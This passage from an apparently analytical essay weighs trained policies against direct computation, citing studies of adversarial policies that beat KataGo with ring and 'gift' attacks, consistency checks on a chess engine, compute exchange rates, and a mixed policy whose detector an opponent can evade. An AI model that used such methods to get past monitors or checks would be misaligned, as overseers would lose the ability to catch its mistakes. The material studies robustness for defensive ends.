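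The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. For example, nearly every decision a shopping policy makes is a one-off if its developer distinguishes prices to the cent, but rounding prices to the nearest $10 leaves few one-offs. Ideally, two cases would count as the same kind only if success on one were good evidence of success on the other, but the rule doesn't provide a way to check this. The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, so it will usually be too low just after the policy moves to a new market or a new group of users.

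Coverage is much lower when measured as a share of all possible situations. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵⁰ possible situations, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A training set of 10¹² distinct examples covers less than 0.1% of them. With 60 features, the same number of examples covers less than 0.0001%.

The two figures don't conflict, because the Good–Turing estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs, while coverage counts them all equally. A few common situations can account for 88% of decisions even if training has missed more than 99.9% of possible situations. The Good–Turing figure is the relevant one for ordinary use, but coverage matters more for a policy with opponents, who may be able to bring about any situation, however rare.

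### Rules and memorized answers

Low coverage of situations in training is a serious problem only for a policy that memorizes. The rule "take the option with the highest expected payoff" applies in all 2⁵⁰ situations, and a network that has learned the rule doesn't need to have seen each one.

It is hard to tell whether a network has learned a rule, because it could also achieve high accuracy on held-out cases by copying the answer to the most similar training case. Better evidence would be success outside the range of the training data, agreement between networks trained on different examples, or predictions that match the rule in cases where memorization would give a different answer. Recent studies have looked for all three kinds of evidence, though mostly with small networks and artificial data.

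*Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a small transformer on arithmetic. The model perfectly solved single-digit problems it hadn't seen, such as 5 + 7, but failed when the inputs could be as large as 19. The paper concludes that the model was filling gaps within its training range and had not learned addition in general. Among the models compared, smaller ones were under more pressure to find the structure of a task, while larger ones tended to settle quickly into memorizing the data.

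*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two diffusion models (networks that generate data by gradually removing noise) that were trained on artificial data built from nested rules. Their training sets shared no examples, yet the two models at first learned the same function, which neither could have done by memorizing. With further training, they began to memorize. The number of training steps before memorization began was proportional to the number of examples, so developers with a larger dataset have a longer period in which to stop training before it begins.

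*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used the third kind of evidence. The researchers trained a transformer to predict sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes, in which each symbol depends on the one before. They compared its predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two had memorized the training processes and inferred which one had produced a sequence, while the other two estimated the statistics from the sequence itself. When the training set contained enough processes, the network skipped memorization and switched abruptly to the better of the two general methods.

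These results support a limited version of premise 3, in which varied data and a well-chosen stopping point can produce a rule that covers unseen cases. But in each study the researchers knew the correct rule in advance. Nobody knows the correct rule for most of the choices a policy might make. Networks that agree with one another may also have learned the same wrong rule, as seems to have happened with programs that play Go.

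### Chance and selection

If cases arrive at random, a policy that fails on one case in a million fails about once in a million decisions. An opponent with a copy of the policy can try cases on the copy until one fails, which takes about a million attempts if the cases are chosen at random. The opponent can then present that case to the real policy every time, and it will always fail, even though its average error rate on random cases is unchanged.

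*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies small games, mostly simplified forms of poker, in which an adversary removed some of a trained agent's actions, either at random or by choosing the ones that mattered most. In one family of games, the advantage of choosing the actions over removing them at random grew from a factor of 2.2 with 50 states to 4.8 with 5,531. This may just be because larger games have more places to look for a weakness. Further training didn't help the agents recover.

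*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests coherence directly by looking for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The engine's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave the evaluation the same. For example, a board without pawns or castling can be rotated or reflected without affecting the game, and playing the only legal move can't change who is winning. The table shows how often the evaluations of the original and changed positions differed by more than a given amount.

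| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. Once Black had played that move, the engine's estimate fell to 0%.

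Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling of rotated and reflected boards with a search that repeatedly modified positions to increase the contradiction. With the engine at a stronger setting, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of random positions and in 0.08–0.2% of positions from three runs of the guided search. Small differences became less common because the search had shifted toward positions with large differences. Similarly, an old language model that judged human-rights cases rarely changed its verdict when a random fact was reworded. But when it had found no violation, it reversed its verdict half the time if the reworded fact was the one it relied on most.

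Adding direct computation helped the chess engine only gradually. Examining eight times as many positions per evaluation reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Averaging the evaluations of all eight rotated and reflected versions of the board completely removes the contradictions between them, but takes eight times the computation. This averaging can't remove the other contradictions so easily, because playing a move leads to a different position, not another view of the same one.

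### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

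The adversary did not play well in general, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. An opponent needs a copy of KataGo to find this weakness, but human experts learned to exploit it without a computer. No single score for playing strength can describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

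Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and evaluates them with its network. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time. Direct computation, such as this search, can inherit the faults of the trained evaluation it uses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- *Training on examples of the attack.* KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack.
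- *Repeated rounds of attack and defense.* The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
- *A different architecture.* They trained a new program based on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods.

The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

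| Program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses worked well against attacks the programs had trained on. After learning from examples, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But it lost again when the shape or surroundings of the ring changed slightly, in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation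 as learning to resist them. In the notation of the first section, this kind of protection raises T.

In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn the many forms they can take, and what it knows about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to rings. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions. This rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When the developer changed the rule in the positions used for the attack, the network's predictions didn't change. If a rule matters in one position in 10,000, a network that ignores it loses almost nothing on average.

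The ring attack also worked on several Go programs that other teams had trained separately. Even the vision transformer, searching 512 positions per move, lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it before. The programs had apparently all learned a similar approximation that works for ordinary groups of stones and fails for rings. Agreement between separately trained networks is therefore evidence that they have learned something general, but not that it is correct.

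These measurements end with the May 2024 version of KataGo. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test, but it suggests that the weakness has survived. A more publicized match in July 2026, in which the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, is less relevant. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes steady play in the deciding game that avoided fights, so the result mainly reflects KataGo's ordinary strength.

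Anyone can practice millions of times against a frozen copy of a model whose weights are public, and a trader who can easily query a policy is in a similar position. Few policies face such an opponent, so Go may seem an unfair test, but it also has features that should make defense easier, as Tseng and colleagues point out. The opponent can only make legal moves, and the programs are far better than people on average.

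### Weighing frequency against stakes

Whether rare failures matter depends on how much harm they do. In the first section's example, training uses 1,000,000 units, a direct answer uses 10 and a trained answer uses 0.01. Over a million decisions, the trained policy uses 1,010,000 units instead of 10,000,000, which saves $8,990 if a unit costs a tenth of a cent. If the policy makes an incoherent choice about once in 100,000 decisions, it makes about ten over the whole run. Assuming direct computation would have avoided these mistakes, they cancel the savings if they lose an average of $899 each.

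If each mistake costs $60, as the dean's three swaps cost the job candidate, the total loss is $600 and the policy still saves $8,390. If each mistake costs $10,000, a single one outweighs all the savings, and the expected loss is $100,000. The policy breaks even at $899 per mistake. The developer may not know whether the policy saves or loses money overall, because a test of 100,000 random cases has a 37% chance of including no mistakes.

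An opponent can make even low-stakes mistakes expensive by triggering them repeatedly. Suppose a trader finds one of the $60 mistakes and triggers it 150 times. The policy loses $9,000, which wipes out the savings, even though those trades make up only 0.015% of the million decisions. The developer of a policy that faces opponents therefore needs to know how much the worst mistake costs and how often someone can trigger it. A limit of ten such trades would cap the loss from this mistake at $600, whatever the policy's average error rate.

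## Dividing the work between training and the moment of choice

A developer can use a trained policy to answer routine cases quickly and direct computation for rare or high-stakes ones. How well this works depends on how each method handles cases that training didn't cover.

### How the two methods use more computation

A chess program given only the rules can search for a move in any position, and with enough computation it would find the best one. A network that picks moves without searching has to learn from millions of games first, and in an unusual position its move is only as good as its generalization from those games. More training makes the network match its data more closely, but if the data rarely contain good moves in some kind of position, even a network that matches them perfectly will rarely play good moves there.

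Chatbot developers face the same choice when they have a reward model, a network that scores answers. The chatbot can write 100 answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one, or the developers can train it until its first answer usually scores well. The first method needs no further training but uses 100 times as much computation on every question.

This difference may matter for safety. A search can arrive at a plan unlike anything the system has done before, so its safety depends mostly on the goal it pursues. A trained policy tends to stay close to the behavior in its training data, so developers can also influence what it does by choosing that data. A more ambitious version of the argument is that a trained policy's errors on unfamiliar cases will shrink predictably as networks grow. This seems doubtful, because steady improvement on familiar cases needn't carry over to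 unfamiliar ones. KataGo, for example, was superhuman in ordinary positions but still lost to the ring attack.

The contrast also depends on the training data staying fixed. A developer with more computation can use search to solve new cases and add the solutions to the training set, which could then include answers that only search would have found.

A network may also learn to search, because training keeps whatever internal computation gives good answers, and for some problems the most reliable method is to compare options. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a network can take in one pass, but a language model takes its own output as input, so it can take many more by writing out its reasoning. Whether a network searches is hard to tell from its behavior, since a large stock of learned shortcuts could look the same on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases, a network that searches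 might do much better, but it would also be harder to predict.

Search has limits of its own outside board games. The number of possible plans grows very quickly, and small errors in predicting each step accumulate over a long plan. Practical planners therefore often take one step, observe the result and plan again, which requires a new search each time.

### Search that trains the policy that guides it

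AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, combines the two methods:

1. A network estimates how good the current position is and gives each legal move a probability.
2. A search looks ahead, mostly along the moves with high probabilities, and uses the network's estimates for the positions it reaches.
3. The program plays a move that the search rates highly.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game.

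Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three moves, and the search raises the second to 0.8. Training then pushes the network's own probability for that move from 0.3 toward 0.8. The next search in a similar position starts from the better move and can use its computation to look further ahead. Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the network with search plays better than the network alone, so its games are useful training material. Repeating the cycle can take a network from random moves to superhuman play without any human games. Semi-amortized inference also refines a quick answer, but here the refined answer also becomes a training target.

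Reinforcement learning for language models follows a similar pattern. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes it as searching over sampled lines of reasoning and using the feedback to update the model's parameters. The trained part can also be a separate network. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model suggests concepts to guide a larger model's attempts at a problem. One call to the small model takes about 24% of the computation of one attempt, so it adds about 3% to the computation of eight attempts.

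Training can also shorten deliberation without replacing it. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) compared translation models trained with and without written reasoning. Training with reasoning improved quality only slightly. But when the models had to reason during use, those trained without reasoning wrote 145% more text than those trained with it at one model size, and 230% more at another.

### Exchange rates between training and search

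Jones measured how far extra training can replace search in Hex, where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength to about a fifteenth, until the search covered only a single position.

Suppose 1,000,000 units of training compute and 15 units of search per decision give a certain strength. At Jones's rate, 10,000,000 units of training and 1 unit of search per decision give the same strength, and this second combination uses less compute in total after about 643,000 decisions. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training to improve play. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve only one case, while training has to improve all of them at once.

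In early reasoning models, training replaced inference at a much less favorable rate, according to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute (the computation used while answering) raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, ten times as much training replaces only about three times as much inference.

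We can use these rates to calculate the best division of work. Suppose training takes T units of computation and each of N later decisions takes c units. If ten times as much training divides c by 10ᵃ, then the total, T + N·c, is lowest when T = a·N·c. The value of a is about 1.18 for Jones's rate and 0.5 for Ord's.

| | Jones's rate | Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computation that should go to training | 54% | 33% |
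| Change in training if there are 100 times as many decisions | 8.3 times as much | 22 times as much |
| Change in computation per decision | 12 times less | 4.6 times less |

At either rate, a policy that makes more decisions should have more training and deliberate less on each decision. For Ord's rate, "training" means only reinforcement learning, which follows a much larger stage of learning to predict text. Both rates measure performance, and the rate for coherence could be different.

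Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in the initial training would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate relies partly on reading Jones as saying that 100 times the training is equivalent to roughly 1,000 times the search. Jones's own figure is 225 (15 × 15), which would reduce the million to about 50,000.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, disputes how reliable these figures are. It notes that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and that better training methods may have improved the rate since. It also points out that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference could solve before, so there is no exchange rate for those tasks.

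Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's written reasoning. Distillation turns one model's direct computation into another's quick answers, so it also matters here whether premise 3 is true, that what holds for the training choices also holds for later ones. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the real fall in cost may be smaller.

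Training and inference can also increase together. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models that make several attempts at each question. For fixed training and inference budgets, they recommend smaller models with longer training and more attempts. On a test of simple reasoning, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 57.9% of questions with about 27 attempts at each, while a model with 901 million parameters succeeded on 18.4% with the one attempt that the same inference budget allowed. All the models were tiny, and one correct attempt counted as success. A real system would still need a way to recognize the correct answer.

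### A mixed policy

A developer can combine quick answers and direct computation as follows:

1. The policy gives a quick answer, which uses 0.01 units of computation.
2. A detector checks whether the case looks unfamiliar or the stakes look high. If neither is true, the quick answer stands.
3. Otherwise, direct computation works out a new answer, which uses 10 units.
4. The new answer joins the training data, so that the policy can later answer similar cases quickly.

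If the detector refers 5% of decisions and uses almost no computation itself, the average decision takes 0.01 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.51 units instead of 10. The break-even point rises only from about 100,100 decisions to 105,400. In the previous section's example, 12% of decisions were of an unseen kind, so a detector that referred all of them would raise the average to 1.21 units.

Step 4 can reduce the number of referrals. If retraining halves the referral rate to 2.5%, the average falls to 0.26 units. But if the retraining uses 100,000 units, the savings only equal that amount after another 400,000 decisions. Retraining can also make the policy forget earlier cases, as happened to the networks that trained on one dataset after another.

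The average must also include the losses from mistakes that the detector misses:

average cost = 0.01 + 0.05 × 10 + q·m·L.

Here q is the share of decisions on which the quick answer is a costly mistake, m is the share of those mistakes that the detector misses, and L is the loss from each mistake. As in the previous section, suppose a unit costs a tenth of a cent and the policy makes ten such mistakes in a million decisions. The table gives the total cost, including training, if the detector catches nine of the ten mistakes and direct computation makes none.

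| Loss per mistake | Quick answers only | Mixed policy | Direct computation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $1,610 | $1,570 | $10,000 |
| $899 | $10,000 | $2,409 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $101,010 | $11,510 | $10,000 |

The mixed policy is barely worth using at $60 per mistake but saves a great deal at $899. At $10,000, the detector would have to catch more than 91.5% of the mistakes to beat direct computation. Referring 5% of cases at random would catch only 5% of the mistakes, so the result depends heavily on how well the detector picks which cases to refer.

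### Why detectors miss important cases

A detector can measure how far a case is from the training data. This would work for the encoder that trained on one and nine measurements and then received eleven. It probably wouldn't work for KataGo's "gift" mistake, because that mistake depends on a rule that rarely matters and can occur in positions that otherwise look ordinary.

Another method is to compare several networks and refer the cases where they disagree for further checking. But separately trained Go programs made the same mistake about rings of stones, so they could have agreed on a wrong answer.

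Estimates of the stakes can be wrong for the same reason the answers are. A detector that used KataGo's own evaluations would have rated the stakes in the ring positions as low. A detector that learns from the same data as the policy is likely to have some of the same gaps, and its success on known mistakes may be weak evidence that it will catch unknown ones.

An opponent can look for cases where the policy makes a mistake and the detector misses it. A detector that catches 99% of mistakes makes a random search for such a case take about 100 times as long, but the opponent can then exploit it repeatedly. If the system also checks a random 1% of decisions, whatever the detector's output, it has a 78% chance of checking at least one of 150 repeated trades. These checks add only 0.1 units per decision, but the system must also respond to any mistakes they reveal.

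### Direct computation that relies on learned values

Most searches stop before the end of the problem and use learned values for the rest. In the earlier wine example, looking a year ahead to the auction corrected the network's value for storing the bottle. But if the network also undervalues the auction, at $50 instead of $70, the calculation gives −2 + 0.9 × 50 = $43, so selling today for $50 still looks better.

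Searching further would reveal the real auction prices, but in a longer problem, correcting the error may take a deeper search than is practical. For example, if every learned value at the end of a ten-step search is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the result is still about 90 too high. KataGo's search had the same problem with ring-shaped groups of stones in Go.

Comparing more options can make the estimated value of the chosen one less accurate. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and random errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of $10. The option with the highest estimate will on average look about $25 better than it is. With ten options, the average overestimate is about $15. The accuracy of the estimates also matters in the simplified mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where adding inference compute is better than adding training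 if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

### Corrections that create conflicts

Even a correct answer from direct computation can make a coherent policy incoherent. Suppose a policy gives options A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1, so its choices can't form a cycle. The detector sends the choice between A and C to direct computation, which correctly finds that C is better. The system now chooses C over A, but it still uses the policy's scores to choose A over B and B over C. A trader can charge it for each swap around this cycle.

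The same can happen with probabilities. The earlier encoder's answers of 76% and 24% were both slightly wrong, but they averaged to the prior of 50%. If the detector sends only positive results for direct computation, the first answer changes to the correct 75%, and the average falls to 49.5%. The bookmaker can then make a sure profit of 50 cents by reversing the earlier bets.

Language models that reason about only some questions could have this problem. The ladder test of preferences scored reasoned and quick answers separately, so it didn't measure how often the two conflict.

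A developer can reduce such conflicts by correcting the underlying scores instead of individual choices. Raising C's score from 1 to 3.5 puts C ahead of both A and B and removes the cycle, whether or not C is better than B. For a large network, correcting the scores means retraining and then checking related choices. Until then, an agent that computes an answer directly needs a record of the earlier answers, and may have to choose between the best answer to the current case and one that fits decisions it can no longer change.

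### What growing compute favors

If training, quick answers and direct computation all become cheaper at the same rate, the break-even number of decisions stays the same. But if computation becomes ten times cheaper, the loss per mistake at which quick answers stop being worthwhile falls from $899 to $89.90. Cheaper computation therefore favors deliberation wherever the harm from a mistake stays the same.

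Inference capacity is also growing faster than compute capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts the year's growth at 4.6-fold for running AI agents and 2.6-fold for compute capacity. If direct computation became cheaper at the faster rate and training at the slower one, the break-even number would rise about 1.8-fold in a year. The real effect is probably smaller, because reinforcement learning also consists largely of running models, which took nearly all the training compute in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*.

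However, the number of decisions is growing too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, the capacity available per token demanded would fall by about two thirds each year. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise prices for the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Those users would then rely more on what the smaller models learned in training. But some of the extra demand for tokens may come from longer reasoning about each decision rather than from more decisions.

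There may also be many more agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's most capable models, or billions that use models requiring less compute. If 100 million copies of a policy each make one decision, a failure rate of one in a million produces about 100 failures. Copies that act for the same person or company also have to make compatible choices.

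Growing compute therefore probably favors training for most routine decisions and deliberation for the small share where mistakes have serious consequences. It helps much less with large sets of linked choices. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With three options per decision, each additional decision triples the number of combinations, so at that growth rate an exhaustive search can cover less than one more decision each year. Going from 20 linked decisions to 30 would take about 12 years. Better algorithms can skip most of the combinations in many problems, but Camara's hardness results suggest that no algorithm can do so for every goal.
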